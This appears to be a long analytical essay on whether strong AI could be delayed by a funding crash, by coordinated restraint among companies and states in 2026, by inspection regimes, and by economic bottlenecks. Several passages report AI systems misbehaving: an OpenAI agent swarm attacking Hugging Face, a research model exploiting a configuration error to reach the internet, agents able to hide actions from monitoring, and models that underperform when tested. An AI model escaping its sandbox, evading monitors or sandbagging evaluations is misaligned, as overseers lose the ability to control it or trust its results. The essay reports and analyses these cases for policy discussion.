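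Local opposition has had less effect so far. Cunningham and colleagues cite at least 20 American data-centre projects cancelled in the first three months of 2026 after local protests, and $85 billion in cancelled projects over three years. The four largest spenders invested more than twice that amount in a single quarter. But arranging a grid connection can take longer than building the data centre, so electricity could become the tighter limit even where residents don't object.

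The computing power used to train leading models has grown four- to fivefold a year since 2010. In 2024 Epoch AI estimated that this could continue until 2030, when training runs would be about 10,000 times as large as GPT-4's, and that electricity and chips would probably be the first physical limits. Money may run short sooner. By some estimates, spending on AI will exceed $1 trillion in 2026, a little under 1% of world output. If it doubled every year, it would reach $16 trillion in 2030, more than a tenth of world output. An investor quoted in Weinberg's *Anthropic's record IPO fails to calm investor fears over AI spending boom* says companies plan to spend only about $5 trillion in total by then. Spending can't keep doubling for long unless AI makes the economy grow much faster.

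Data could run short too. Researchers at Epoch AI estimated in 2024 that developers would use up the public stock of human writing between 2026 and 2032. Developers have since relied more on training by trial and error, which requires tasks whose answers a computer can check. AI can help produce many of these tasks, at least in mathematics and programming. Strong AI would also have to do work such as running a school or settling a dispute between colleagues, for which there is no similar supply of training tasks.

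Finally, the returns to research could keep falling. The usual example is computer chips, where keeping up the historical rate of improvement took about 18 times as many researchers by the 2010s as in the early 1970s. Chips kept improving because rising sales let companies keep hiring. Falling returns therefore seldom stop a technology by themselves, but they make it more vulnerable to a loss of funding.

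Software might not make up for a lack of chips either. Cunningham and colleagues discuss evidence that many of the best algorithmic improvements help much more in large training runs than in small ones. If a chip shortage kept developers from doing larger runs, some of the improvements AI researchers found would be of little use until more chips arrived.

### Would a stall prevent strong AI or postpone it?

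Suppose strong AI needs 1,000 times as much computing power as companies use now. The world's computing capacity for AI has been growing about 3.3-fold a year, and at that rate companies would reach this level in just under six years. Suppose instead that a crash holds budgets flat for five years, while each dollar buys 35% more computing power every year. By the end of the slump, companies could afford about 4.5 times as much computing power as before. If the old rate of growth then returned, they would reach the goal about nine and a half years after the crash began, so a five-year slump would delay strong AI by less than four years. If budgets never grew again, reaching the goal would take 23 years.

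The figure of 1,000 is invented, and nobody knows whether any amount of computing power would be enough to produce strong AI with present methods. The calculation shows only that a loss of funding would delay strong AI without preventing it, provided that chips keep getting cheaper and somebody eventually wants to pay for the work again.

Funding for AI has collapsed twice. In 1973 the mathematician James Lighthill told the British government that the field had not delivered what it promised, and the government ended most of its support. American agencies also cut funding in the 1970s. Money returned in the 1980s for expert systems, programs that applied rules collected from specialists. These proved expensive to maintain, and from 1987 the market for the special computers that ran them collapsed.

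Research continued through both slumps. During the second, small groups developed networks that could read handwritten cheques, and a design published in 1997 later became standard for speech recognition and translation. Meanwhile, video game players were paying for better graphics chips. In 2012 three researchers in Toronto used two of these chips to train a network that easily won the main image recognition contest, and investment soon followed. More money in the 1970s might not have helped much, because computers then were far too slow for the methods that eventually worked.

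The next AI slump could do more damage than earlier ones. AI companies are now the main customers for the most advanced chips, so if they stopped buying, nobody else would pay for improvements on the same scale. A Federal Reserve research note compares the present boom with that of the 1990s, when companies laid far more optical fibre than anyone could use. Internet companies could still use much of that fibre cheaply years later. Data-centre buildings and power lines would also last, but AI chips become outdated within a few years.

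The two earlier slumps are also biased evidence, since people study them only because AI recovered. American astronauts stopped going to the Moon in 1972, after their government lost interest in paying, and nobody has landed there since, although the technology worked and no law forbade it. But Moon landings had no commercial customers, whereas businesses already spend tens of billions of dollars a year on weak AI. Those sales would probably keep some research going through a crash, as sales of ordinary computers kept chips improving through the earlier slumps. They would help less if present methods had reached their limit, because progress would then depend on a new idea, and money can't guarantee when somebody will have one.

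## Whether rival companies and states can hold back

AI companies could choose to slow down even without a slump. But each has a reason not to slow down first, because a rival could use the time to pull ahead. Governments have the same worry about other countries. Whether companies and governments hold back depends largely on how dangerous they think the race is and what they expect each other to do.

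### A race between two players

Suppose A and B each choose once between racing to build strong AI and holding back. In each cell, A's payoff comes first.

| | B holds back | B races |
|---|---|---|
| A holds back | 3, 3 | 0, 5 |
| A races | 5, 0 | 1, 1 |

Suppose two rivals, A and B, can each race to build strong AI or hold back. If B holds back, A gets 5 by racing and 3 by holding back. If B races, A gets 1 by racing and nothing by holding back. Racing is better for A whatever B does, and the same is true for B, so both race and get 1 each, when they could have had 3 each by holding back. This is a prisoner's dilemma. Promises don't solve it, because each player gains by breaking them. The players need enforcement, such as a fine of more than 2 for racing, which would make holding back the better choice whatever the other player does.

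Now suppose that if anyone races, there is a chance *q* of a disaster that lowers both players' payoffs by 10. Racing alone then has an expected payoff of 5 − 10*q*. If *q* is above 0.2, this is less than the 3 that A gets when both hold back, so A does best to hold back if B does. But if B races, A faces the same risk of disaster either way and still gets 1 more by racing too. Game theorists call this an assurance game. It has two stable outcomes, one in which both hold back and one in which both race.

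Grace's game had the same structure, but the payoffs here also let us work out how much trust is enough. If A thinks B will hold back with probability *p*, A should hold back too if

*p* > 1 / (10*q* − 1)

A needs to be more than 67% sure that B will hold back if *q* is 0.25, but only 50% sure if *q* is 0.3 and 25% sure if *q* is 0.5. With more rivals, it is harder to be confident that all of them will hold back. If a company has four rivals and each is 90% likely to hold back, independently of the others, the chance that all four do is 0.9^4, or about 66%.

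Rivals can also disagree about which game they are playing. If A estimates *q* at 0.3 and B estimates it at 0.1, B will race whatever A does, and A will race too if it knows that B will. Evidence that convinced B of the danger could then deter it as much as a fine would.

Connor Martin, a former US Treasury official, says in the Council on Foreign Relations' *Why AI’s Biggest Rivals Are Suddenly Calling for Restraint* that the leading companies see a kind of prisoner's dilemma, in which neither Anthropic nor OpenAI wants to slow down without some assurance that the other won't take advantage. In a strict prisoner's dilemma, assurance would be useless, because a company certain that its rival would hold back should still race ahead. If assurance is what the companies lack, they must already think the danger is great enough that each would rather hold back if the other did. But a company that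 meant to race regardless would also have reason to ask its rivals for assurances.

### What companies and governments did in 2026

Most of the calls for restraint in 2026 did not slow anything directly.

| Date | Event | Effect on development | How long |
|---|---|---|---|
| February | Anthropic drops its pledge to pause | None | – |
| By August | "Pacing the Frontier" letter | None directly | – |
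| August | OpenAI pauses some training | Stopped part of it | Two weeks |
| 12 September | Anthropic's chief executive calls for slower progress | None directly | – |
| 20 September | OpenAI pauses training of its most capable models | Stopped most of it | 11 days |
| Late September | US–China hotline and dialogue | None | – |
| Late September | White House accord | None directly | – |
| 22 November | Meta's AI chief denies that superintelligence is inevitable | None | – |
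| November to January | Anthropic delays training its next model | Slowed it | At least six weeks |

Anthropic had promised to pause development if its safeguards were inadequate. In February it dropped the promise and said it would not pause without a significant lead. A player in the assurance game would adopt this policy if it expected its rivals to race.

The mood changed in July, when a swarm of OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. OpenAI then paused part of its training. In *Pushing or Pacing or Pulling Back From the AI Frontier?*, Siegler (2026) compared the industry in August to a motor race under a yellow flag, when drivers must slow down and may not overtake. He admitted that the comparison was imperfect because the companies had no formal agreement. They also had no equivalent of race officials, who can see every car and penalise overtaking.

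Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, took up the letter's phrase in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026). He gave two reasons for slowing down. AI had begun to speed up the development of its successors, and he feared that within 6 to 12 months a swarm like the one at OpenAI could take over the entire internet. He proposed three steps:

1. Every leading company gives outside evaluators the same access as employees.
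2. Companies in democratic countries agree on safety standards and on limits to the rate of progress.
3. Democratic governments try to coordinate with authoritarian ones.

Anthropic committed itself only to the first step of the plan. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, agreed that frontier AI development needed pacing and promised to admit evaluators too, while Elon Musk of xAI wrote only "Dario is right." Outlook India's *Why AI’s Frontier Leaders Are Warning About The Race They Started* notes that neither endorsed the whole plan. According to Goertzel's *The Depth-Psychology of Dario’s Precalculatedly Abortive “AI Slowdown”* (2026), Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind was more cautious, the White House pushed back, and Beijing called the proposal a "Cold War playbook".

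OpenAI stopped training again eight days later, after a research model exploited a configuration error to reach the internet. The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns* reports that the company had teams of agents try to break out of its restricted environments, fixed the flaws they found, and resumed on 1 October. The company later said that the pause had a "real competitive cost". It ended the pause when it was satisfied with the repairs, regardless of what its rivals were doing.

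In late September the leading American companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a voluntary agreement that recommended outside checks similar to Amodei's first step. The United States and China also agreed on a hotline for reporting AI incidents and on further talks, but neither this agreement nor the accord limited what anyone could build.

On 22 November Alexandr Wang, Meta's chief AI officer, wrote that superintelligence was arriving and that people might not be able to control it. TheWrap's *Meta AI Chief Warns Against Handing Over Society to Artificial Superintelligence* reports that he also called "lazy" the idea that superintelligence is inevitable and people can only try to make it safe. ETV Bharat's *Superintelligence Is Near, Warns Meta's Alexandr Wang* (2026) reports that he added the next day that "this path is not inevitable" and cited Meta's decision to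 delay the launch of its Muse model for months. Delaying a launch restrains a company less than delaying training, because the company can still use the model internally. Will Fithian, a statistician at Berkeley quoted by Common Dreams, noted that Wang did not say Meta would slow down or ask the government to make it do so.

Still, such statements could matter in an assurance game. If *q* is 0.3, a company that thinks its rival is less than 50% likely to hold back should race. A belief in inevitability could therefore be self-fulfilling, as Fisher and Severini warned, but a rival's credible denial could weaken that belief. Wang's denial would have been more credible if Meta had given something up at the same time.

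Anthropic put off pretraining its next model from November to January, as Amodei announced in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), published on 30 November. Pretraining is the longest and most expensive stage of building a language model, in which the model learns from a huge body of data. According to UA.News' *OpenAI and Anthropic Call for a Slowdown in AI Development* (2026), Anthropic had moved dozens of engineers from improving its models to safety and related work, and was moving more than 100 other employees. It continued smaller experiments, which will make up for some of the lost time, and it may extend the delay if its security is not good enough by January.

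Amodei stressed that no incident had prompted Anthropic's decision to delay model training (Lotz, 2026, *Anthropic CEO delays model training, urges AI guardrails*). This makes the delay the best evidence from 2026 that a company can slow down before anything forces it to. OpenAI published proposals for common limits the same day but announced no new pause.

Anthropic may have had selfish reasons as well. It used the time partly to make its models harder to steal, and a thief would benefit from its research without paying for it. Amodei also thinks that responsible companies attract better staff. He asks new recruits to tell the companies they turned down which of Anthropic's practices persuaded them, and says those companies then become much more interested in the practice. In the game without a disaster, holding back would become the better choice if good staff and loyal customers added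 more than 2 to its payoff. OpenAI's promise to admit evaluators fits this account, but a company gives up much less by admitting evaluators than by delaying its next model.

### How much time a slowdown could buy

Anthropic also promised to wait 14 days after training any model that advances the frontier before using it for research aimed at making later models more capable. Amodei wants a law that would initially set this wait at perhaps 60 to 90 days. If a company trains such a model every four months and makes no progress while it waits, a 14-day wait cuts its pace by about 10%, a 60-day wait by a third and a 90-day wait by 43%. The real effect would be smaller, because researchers could keep working with older models.

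Häggström (2026), in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, considers 14 days hopelessly short, calculating that the delays would add up to only 84 days over six more generations of models. He had earlier compared Amodei to someone driving at 90 km/h through thick fog near the Grand Canyon who proposes slowing to 50 km/h, when the only safe course is to stop. He now thinks 85 km/h would have been a fairer figure than 50. On the figures above, the voluntary 14-day wait would slow the car to about 81 km/h and the 90-day wait to about 51 km/h.

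Häggström wants companies to stop unilaterally and raise awareness, a position its supporters call SURA. He argues that a company on course to destroy the world should take any chance to delay that outcome, whatever its rivals do. Dropping out is the worse choice in the two-player game only because of the assumption that one racer is as dangerous as two. If A could cut the chance of disaster by more than 10 percentage points by dropping out, A should drop out even if B kept racing. If the disaster counted as a loss of 1,000 instead of 10, a cut of a tenth of a percentage point would be enough. With several other companies still racing, one company's withdrawal might not directly reduce the danger much, so Häggström's case depends largely on whether it would change the minds of other companies, voters and governments.

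Amodei rejects stopping or pausing AI development as infeasible and undesirable, partly because authoritarian states might then build powerful AI first. StanislavKrym's *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (2026) quotes Amodei's estimate that American companies are rarely more than a few months apart, and rarely more than 6 to 12 months ahead of Chinese models. A six-week pause would use up between an eighth and a quarter of that lead if Chinese developers kept their pace.

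This limits what the United States can do alone. If American companies are nine months ahead and slow down by a third, Chinese companies working at full speed would catch up in 27 months, by which time the slowdown would have delayed American AI by nine months. The total delay can't exceed the American lead, however the companies spread it, unless they accept being overtaken. But Amodei hopes to gain "an extra year or two", which is longer than most of his own estimated range for the lead. He can get that much time only if China slows down too, or if Chinese developers depend so heavily on copying American models that they slow down when American companies do.

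Even a successful slowdown might not prevent strong AI. OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future* proposes limits on how far superintelligence may exceed human intelligence, which developers could raise as safety improved. Strong AI only has to match people at nearly all their work, so a limit set a little above human ability could still allow it. The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act, which Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar introduced in September, would go further by prohibiting superintelligence, but its pause on other advanced AI would last only until the government had set safety rules. Most of the restraint proposed in 2026 would therefore affect when strong AI arrives and how people control it, without preventing it.

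### What inspectors could check

Inspection can make restraint worthwhile even if it misses many breaches. Suppose both players promise to hold back, and inspectors have a chance *d* of catching cheating early enough for the other player to join the race. With no risk of disaster, a player who cheats can expect 5(1 − *d*) + *d*, or 5 − 4*d*. This is less than the 3 from mutual restraint if *d* is above 50%. If racing also brings a 10% chance of disaster, *d* need only be 25%, though catching cheating early enough is difficult.

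Chips are the easiest thing to monitor. ASML, a Dutch company, is the only commercial supplier of the machines that print the finest circuits, and TSMC in Taiwan makes most of the leading AI chips. A few governments could require these companies and their customers to record where every large batch of chips goes. A data centre with 100,000 advanced chips uses about 140 megawatts, roughly as much electricity as 100,000 American homes, so its owner would struggle to hide it from the power company or satellites.

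OpenAI's *Governance of superintelligence* (2023) proposed an international agency that would inspect any project above a certain level of capability or computing power, as the International Atomic Energy Agency inspects nuclear sites. It suggested that tracking chips and energy use might make this workable. It also raised a possible collective limit on how fast AI capabilities grow each year, more than three years before Amodei called for pacing.

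This kind of monitoring would be harder if training needed fewer chips. If software efficiency keeps tripling every year, a model that takes 100,000 chips to train today will take about 1,200 in four years. Those chips would use less than two megawatts and could fit in an ordinary industrial building. Inspectors would have to keep lowering the size at which their rules applied, and each time they would have more sites to visit.

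Once a developer releases an open model by publishing its weights, the numbers it learned in training, anyone with suitable hardware can copy and modify it, and governments cannot recall the copies by treaty. Developers can also catch up more cheaply through distillation, which means training a model on a stronger model's answers. The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder's 3 steps to pace AI development* reports that Amodei wants protection against unauthorised distillation and theft, along with limits on sales of advanced chips and chipmaking equipment to China.

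Counting chips also doesn't show how people use them. Anthropic could break its 14-day promise without buying any new chips or using noticeably more power. An inspector would need to see records of which models staff used and for what. Embedded evaluators could check these records, much as some bank regulators place supervisors alongside a bank's employees.

An early trial at OpenAI suggests both the value of such access and its limits. According to The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026), evaluators from METR and Redwood Research found a flaw that agents could have used to hide hundreds of their actions from monitoring. OpenAI told the evaluators it had fixed every flaw that affected its production safeguards, but they had not verified the fixes. Evaluators also can't inspect a laboratory they don't know exists, so they would be most useful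 at companies that want rivals to believe what they say.

| Promise | Useful evidence | What inspectors could miss |
|---|---|---|
| No training runs above a set size | Chip sales, power use, site visits | Work spread over many sites, or more efficient methods |
| Delay in training the next model | Computing logs, interviews with staff | Small experiments that prepare for it |
| No use of a new model for AI research for 14 days | Records of internal use | Results that staff pass on informally |
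| No model above a capability limit without safeguards | Standard tests | Models that do worse when tested than in use |

A capability limit also needs a common measure. OpenAI suggests using perplexity, which measures how well a model predicts text, together with other tests. A perplexity of 10 means the model is on average as uncertain as if it were choosing among ten equally likely continuations. Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, had called for shared measures of progress in an essay of 22 November, according to People Matters' *OpenAI proposes limits on superintelligence to preserve human control*. But he has acknowledged that laboratories calculate perplexity differently, so their figures are hard to compare. A model can also become much better at programming through trial and error without becoming better at predicting text, so a limit on perplexity alone would miss some of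 the most important progress.

### Why many people expect a slowdown to fail

Martin finds a "collective fatalism" in the industry, a belief that someone will eventually invent any technology that can be invented. If that is right, an indefinite pause is impractical, and pacing can at most slow development enough for safeguards to catch up. In a 2023 note quoted in Tiền Phong's *OpenAI kêu gọi kìm hãm trí tuệ nhân tạo*, OpenAI's leaders similarly argued that stopping superintelligence would take something like a global surveillance regime, and that even this might not work.

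OpenAI's position has shifted slightly since 2023, when its *Planning for AGI and beyond* said that stopping AGI forever was neither possible nor desirable. In November 2026 the company wrote that it would rather never build superintelligence than give up human control of the future. That statement is about a more powerful technology than AGI and does not yet commit OpenAI to anything, but it presents not building the technology as an option.

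Investors are another obstacle to a slowdown. AI shares fell after Amodei's September essay, and Martin cites a projection that spending on AI infrastructure could reach 2.5% of American output in 2027. A long slowdown would therefore hurt many people outside the industry, who would press the government to end it. Jensen Huang, whose company Nvidia sells the chips, disagrees with Amodei and Altman's view that the industry needs to slow down.

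Slowing down could save AI companies money. UA.News' *OpenAI 和 Anthropic 提议放缓人工智能的发展* quotes Semafor editor Reed Albergotti, who argues that each improvement requires exponentially more spending, and that investors could see a clearer path to profit if the companies stopped spending billions on an endless race. Anthropic's shares rose 16% on the day it announced its delay, but this is weak evidence that investors approved, because a broker recommended the shares that day and they also joined a major index.

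The law may be a more immediate problem. If competitors agree to slow down together, the authorities could treat the agreement as a cartel, and OpenAI has asked members of Congress whether such an agreement would be legal. Governments have laws against cartels because companies often manage to hold back together when doing so is profitable. The same laws make it harder for AI companies to give each other the assurance they say they need. Congress could remove this obstacle by permitting such agreements or by setting the limits itself, as Amodei wants. He accepts that passing laws takes time and suggests that companies set voluntary standards in the meantime.

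No American law could bind China, though. Mint sets out the common objection that even a feasible pause would not last, because both countries desperately fear falling behind. Critics reply that a disaster would harm China too. Both points can be true, since each side in an assurance game can want to avoid a disaster and still race because it expects the other to.

American policy may strengthen China's reasons to race. Amodei wants the United States to coordinate with China on safety while keeping its controls on chip exports. The controls help American companies keep their lead, which gives them room to slow down, but they also mean that China would be agreeing to stay behind. If this reduced China's payoff from mutual restraint from 3 to 1, China would have to put the chance of disaster above 40%, instead of 20%, for holding back to be its best reply to American restraint. The United States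 could offer something in return, such as access to medicines and other products of American AI. Relaxing the controls might also persuade China to hold back, but it would do the most damage if China accepted the chips and kept racing.

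## Whether strong AI would transform economic growth

China would give up much less by holding back on strong AI if the technology raised growth by one percentage point a year than if it raised growth by 30 points. Estimates from economic models span that whole range. The models differ mainly in how many tasks they assume people will still do, and for how long.

### More workers without more births

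After a good year, a country can pay for more machines, power stations and research, but its number of workers depends on how many children people had decades ago. In *Explosive growth from AI automation*, Erdil and Besiroglu (2023) argue that strong AI would remove this limit, because anyone who wanted 1,000 more workers could buy chips and robots to do the work. They wrote the paper at Epoch AI, before they co-founded Mechanize.

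Growth would keep speeding up if doubling an economy's investment in everything it can buy more than doubled its output. Suppose machines and buildings account for a third of production and the number of workers stays the same. Doubling the machines and buildings then raises output by a factor of 2^(1/3), or 26%. If the returns to research are 0.32, as the economist Nicholas Bloom and colleagues estimate for the American economy, doubling research eventually improves technology by about 25%. Together these gains raise output by 57%, which is less than double, so the next round of gains is smaller and the acceleration dies out.

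If the economy can double its workers too, the first step doubles output instead of adding 26%, and the better technology brings the total to 2.5 times the original. Each round is then larger than the last. In general, growth keeps speeding up if

*b* + *r* > 1

where *r* is the return to research and *b* is the share of production that comes from things money can buy more of. With *r* at 0.32, *b* has to be above 0.68. It is about a third while people do the work, and with strong AI it would be close to 1, less the share that belongs to land and anything else nobody can make more of.

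Labour also counted towards *b* for as long as richer societies had more children. As Davidson argues, machines that could replace workers would restore that feedback. According to Erdil and Besiroglu, he estimated about a 30% chance that growth would exceed 30% a year this century if people develop sufficiently advanced AI.

The case requires only that twice as many workers with twice as many machines can make about twice as much, and that research yields some return. It doesn't depend on the disputed figures for ancient populations.

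Erdil and Besiroglu also consider an economy in which technology never improves. Growth then depends on how much of its output the economy saves and on what an AI worker costs. They estimate that enough chips and electricity to match a human brain's computing power would cost about $15,000 per worker. At that price, their model reaches 30% growth with an ordinary savings rate of about 20%.

This result depends heavily on the cost of an AI worker. If the brain does ten times as much computing as they assumed, which they consider possible, an AI worker would cost $150,000 and the economy would have to save everything it produced. They expected chip prices to halve about every two and a half years, which would offset a tenfold increase in cost in a little over eight years. The $15,000 also excludes robots. They cite a price of about $100,000 for an industrial welding robot, and if every AI worker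 needed one, the required saving rate would be 83%. Many AI workers would need no body, and robots should get cheaper as factories make more of them. Still, the argument that relies on research is more convincing than the one that relies on cheap workers alone.

### The tasks that people still do

Both versions assume that AI can replace people at practically every task. Most economists who doubt that growth would explode think some tasks will still need people, and that these tasks will hold back the rest of the economy.

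How much they hold it back depends on the elasticity of substitution, which measures how easily more of one task makes up for less of another. At an elasticity of 0.5, if a task becomes 10% cheaper than the others, its use rises only about 5% relative to theirs. When the elasticity is below 1, every task is essential and no amount of one can fully replace another, just as a hospital without nurses could not treat patients even with unlimited diagnoses.

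Suppose an economy has ten equally important tasks and an elasticity of 0.5. If *x* stands for the amount of each task, output is

10 / (1/*x*₁ + 1/*x*₂ + … + 1/*x*₁₀)

With one unit of every task, output is 10/10, or 1. If AI makes five of the tasks free and unlimited, their fractions fall to zero and output rises to 10/5, or 2. If the workers who did those tasks all move to the other five, each remaining task gets twice as much labour, its fraction falls to a half, and output rises to 10/2.5, or 4.

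| Share of tasks automated | Output if workers stay put | Output if workers move to the remaining tasks |
|---|---|---|
| None | 1 | 1 |
| 50% | 2 | 4 |
| 90% | 10 | 100 |
| 95% | 20 | 400 |
| 99% | 100 | 10,000 |

These gains are larger than in the earlier example of Drexler's services, where automating 90% of tasks raised output only tenfold even though workers moved to the remaining tasks. That economy needed its tasks in fixed proportions, so plenty of one could not even partly make up for a shortage of another. Estimates of the elasticity vary widely. Erdil and Besiroglu cite a range of 0.45 to 0.87 for machines and workers in the United States, while some economists use 0.3 for tasks. If 90% of tasks were automated and workers moved to the rest, output would rise about 27-fold with an elasticity of 0.3 and about 2,200-fold with an elasticity of 0.7.

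The example also overstates the benefit of AI, since no task would be completely free. Erdil and Besiroglu estimated in 2023 that all the world's computing hardware could run at most about 100 million AI workers. There is much more hardware now, but a company still has to pay for each hour a machine works.

The last tasks matter most because each remaining task limits everything else. In the right-hand column, automating the first 10% of tasks adds only 23% to output, while going from 80% to 90% multiplies output by four. If AI took over 1% of the original tasks every year, growth would look like this:

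| Share of tasks automated at the start of the year | Growth that year |
|---|---|
| None | 2% |
| 50% | 4% |
| 80% | 11% |
| 90% | 23% |
| 95% | 56% |

Growth would not reach 30% a year until AI had automated about 92% of tasks. Halfway through, growth would be 4%, and an observer might reasonably conclude that AI was a useful but ordinary technology.

Growth need not speed up at all if automation gets harder as it proceeds. If AI took over 1% of the remaining tasks each year, growth would stay at about 2% forever, and automating 95% of the original tasks would take 300 years. Aghion, Jones and Jones, in *Artificial Intelligence and Economic Growth*, found a similar path in a fuller model with ordinary investment. In one simulation, workers still earn about two-thirds of all income in the long run, although machines do almost everything. Automated tasks become so cheap that people spend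 a smaller share of their income on them, while tasks still done by people become relatively expensive. Economists call this Baumol's cost disease, after William Baumol, who described it in 1967.

Their model explains well why two centuries of automation have left growth in the leading economies fairly steady. It also allows explosive growth if AI automates the production of all goods and ideas. Strong AI by definition does *nearly* all economically valuable work, and in the example, doing 99% of the work rather than 95% makes a 25-fold difference.

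### How fast the remaining tasks might disappear

Charles Jones, whose earlier model implied that some industrial revolution was inevitable, has since tried to estimate how quickly machines remove bottlenecks. *Past Automation and Future A.I* (Jones and Tonetti, 2026), a preliminary draft from March, calls these bottlenecks, the tasks still left to humans, "weak links". Jones and Tonetti calculate that 87% of the growth in American business's total factor productivity from 1950 to 2023 would not have happened if machines had taken over no more tasks after 1950. Automation helped mainly because machines improve much faster than people, by at least three percentage points a year on a given task.

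That history relies on a record of which tasks machines took over in each year. Jones and Tonetti got the record by asking ChatGPT's research tool, which they call a "heroic measurement". Nobody has a better record, but the result depends on how accurate the tool's answers are.

They then ask what would happen if AI became infinitely productive at some kinds of work and nothing else changed. Software makes up about 2% of the American economy, and with an elasticity of 0.3, unlimited free software would raise output by less than 1%. If AI did all cognitive work, which they put at about a third of the economy, output would rise by only 18%.

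The 18% estimate doesn't count what displaced workers could produce in other jobs. If half of all workers do cognitive tasks, and they all move to the remaining human tasks and do them as well as the people already there, the same formula gives a gain of about 48%. Retraining a software engineer as a nurse or an electrician takes time, so the gain may be closer to 18% at first and closer to 48% after people have retrained. Neither gain would be an industrial revolution, but both estimates assume AI that does only cognitive work, which would not be strong AI.

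In Jones and Tonetti's simulations of future growth, automation can spread to new tasks and speed up research. In one version, machines improve at the rate they have across American business as a whole. Growth reaches only 2.5% a year by 2075, and people in 2060 are 13% richer than if growth had stayed constant. In the other, machines everywhere improve as fast as they have in the computer industry. Growth starts at 4.2%, passes 6% by 2030 and approaches 10% by 2040. Income then becomes infinite before 2060 unless some essential tasks always need a person.

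Infinite income is a sign that the model no longer describes anything real, as with Roodman's projection for 2047. The finite results are more informative. If people always have to do 3% of tasks, growth eventually falls to 0.5% a year, the rate at which Jones and Tonetti assume people get better at their work. The economy would be far richer by then, but would grow more slowly than it does today.

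The slow version is also close to a threshold. If the share of tasks done by humans shrinks towards zero without ever reaching it, growth explodes when the strength of the feedback is above 1. Jones and Tonetti estimate that strength at 0.95 for business as a whole and 2.06 for computers. A modest error in the first figure would change what happens in the very long run, though probably not in the next few decades.

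Their results are therefore mostly about when strong AI will arrive. Growth stays low in the slow version because people still do essential tasks for generations, so strong AI in the strict sense doesn't exist yet. Jones (2026) makes the same point in *A.I. and Our Economic Future*, arguing that growth can't accelerate until machines have removed the vast majority of weak links. For example, a computer can invert a matrix almost instantly, but a person still has to decide which matrix to invert.

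Bayesian Investor's *Weak links and limits to economic growth* (2026) replies that automation will come earlier than Jones is willing to imagine, and predicts growth of at least 30% by 2040. Coey's *Why Economists and AI optimists talk past each other* (2026) also traces the disagreement to how seriously each side takes bottlenecks.

### Ten-year estimates for weak AI

The best-known low estimate of AI's effect on the economy covers weak AI over a single decade. Daron Acemoglu produced it in 2024 by multiplying four numbers to calculate how much AI would add to total factor productivity. Philippe Aghion and Simon Bunel used the same formula that year and got a result ten times as high. The MIT Stone Center's *Forecasting the Impacts of AI on Productivity* compares their assumptions.

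| Factor | Acemoglu | Aghion and Bunel | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Share of the economy made up of tasks AI could affect | 20% | 60% | 3.0 |
| Share of those tasks it would be profitable to automate | 23% | 50% | 2.2 |
| Average cost saving on each task | 27% | 40% | 1.5 |
| Labour's share of the value produced | 53.5% | 57% | 1.07 |
| Productivity gain over ten years | 0.66% | 6.8% | About 10 |

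The gap arises because Aghion and Bunel chose a higher number than Acemoglu at every step, and the differences multiply. Combining Acemoglu's figure for the tasks AI could affect with Aghion and Bunel's figures for everything else gives a gain of about 2.3%.

Acemoglu's 23% comes from a study of computer vision, which may be a poor guide to systems that write, program and use other software. AI agents have also improved a lot since 2024, so his first two figures now look low. But even Aghion and Bunel's estimate is less than 0.7 percentage points a year. That would be a large gain by recent standards, but far from an industrial revolution.

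The formula doesn't work for strong AI. If AI could affect every task, and automating all of them were profitable and cost nothing, the first three factors would each be 100% and the gain would be 57%. Spread over ten years, that is under 5% a year. The result is this low because the formula adds up savings on today's costs and leaves out the new workers that an economy could then build. It works well for small changes, and both papers used it for those.

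*From AI boom to economic bust*, a sceptical essay published in The Korea Times in October 2026, argues that AI will do little for care, construction and hospitality. Even if AI doubled productivity in manufacturing, law and banking, which make up about 20% of the American and British economies, total output would rise by only 20%. If the elasticity of substitution between sectors' outputs were 0.5 and workers did not change sectors, the gain would be about 11%. This is a good argument against expecting a boom from today's AI, but strong AI would also be able to build houses and look after the elderly.

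### Limits that strong AI might not remove

The need for physical work might still slow research. In *Economic Scenarios for Transformative AI*, Korinek, Jones and colleagues (2026) found that AI's contribution to new ideas would add well under 1% to labour productivity by 2030, even if AI did almost half of today's cognitive work. In their model, physical tasks continue to hold research back. They don't allow for rapid progress in robotics, though, and consider the figure a likely lower bound.

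Strong AI could also do laboratory work and run thousands of experiments at once, but it could not speed up experiments that are inherently slow. If doctors need to follow patients for five years to learn whether a drug is safe, ten times as many laboratories can test ten times as many drugs, but each result still takes five years. Erdil and Besiroglu reply that growth could explode without faster research, because the number of AI workers would still grow. They admit that explosive growth would be significantly harder to achieve this way, and the cost of robots makes it harder still.

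Energy and land will eventually limit growth, but how soon is disputed. Erdil and Besiroglu calculate that the Earth receives about 1,000 times as much energy from sunlight as people use, and that built-up areas cover only about 1.5% of habitable land. They conclude that output could grow about 100-fold before either became a hard limit, even if nobody learned to use them more efficiently. At 30% a year, that would take less than 18 years. They overestimate the available land, because much of the other 98.5% is farmland or forest that people also need. But even tenfold growth in a decade would be an industrial revolution, and the economy would reach that point before it ran out of land.

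The speed of construction is a more serious obstacle. An economy growing 30% a year needs to double its power stations, factories and data centres about every two and a half years. China grew about 10% a year for long periods and about 15% at its fastest, so strong AI would have to double the best pace on record. Erdil and Besiroglu think this is plausible because AI workers would help with the building, and they find that investment delays of a few years reduce growth only slightly. However, China was copying existing technology, and no country has tried to expand its whole economy by 30% a year.

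They also used how often obstacles have appeared in the past to estimate the chance of a new one. Growth has become about 30 times as fast since early farming, and they count one major obstacle in that time, the slowdown in population growth. A rule of thumb then gives a 40% chance that another will appear before growth speeds up another tenfold. They think the true chance is much lower, but one past case is too little evidence to be very confident either way.

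Governments could deliberately create a bottleneck, for example by requiring a human judge, doctor or teacher. Erdil and Besiroglu think such laws are unlikely to prevent explosive growth, because a country would give up so much by keeping them. They compare AI with nuclear weapons, which governments have controlled imperfectly, rather than with nuclear power.

By their own formula, output can rise only eightfold if the laws keep a quarter of tasks human and the elasticity is a third. They think a quarter is pessimistic, but about a fifth of American workers already hold a government licence for their job, and many of them belong to professions that know how to defend licensing requirements. An eightfold rise over ten years is growth of 23% a year, but over 50 years it is only about 4%. In both cases growth then falls back to whatever the remaining human work allows, so even the faster rise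 might be too brief to count as a *lasting* increase.

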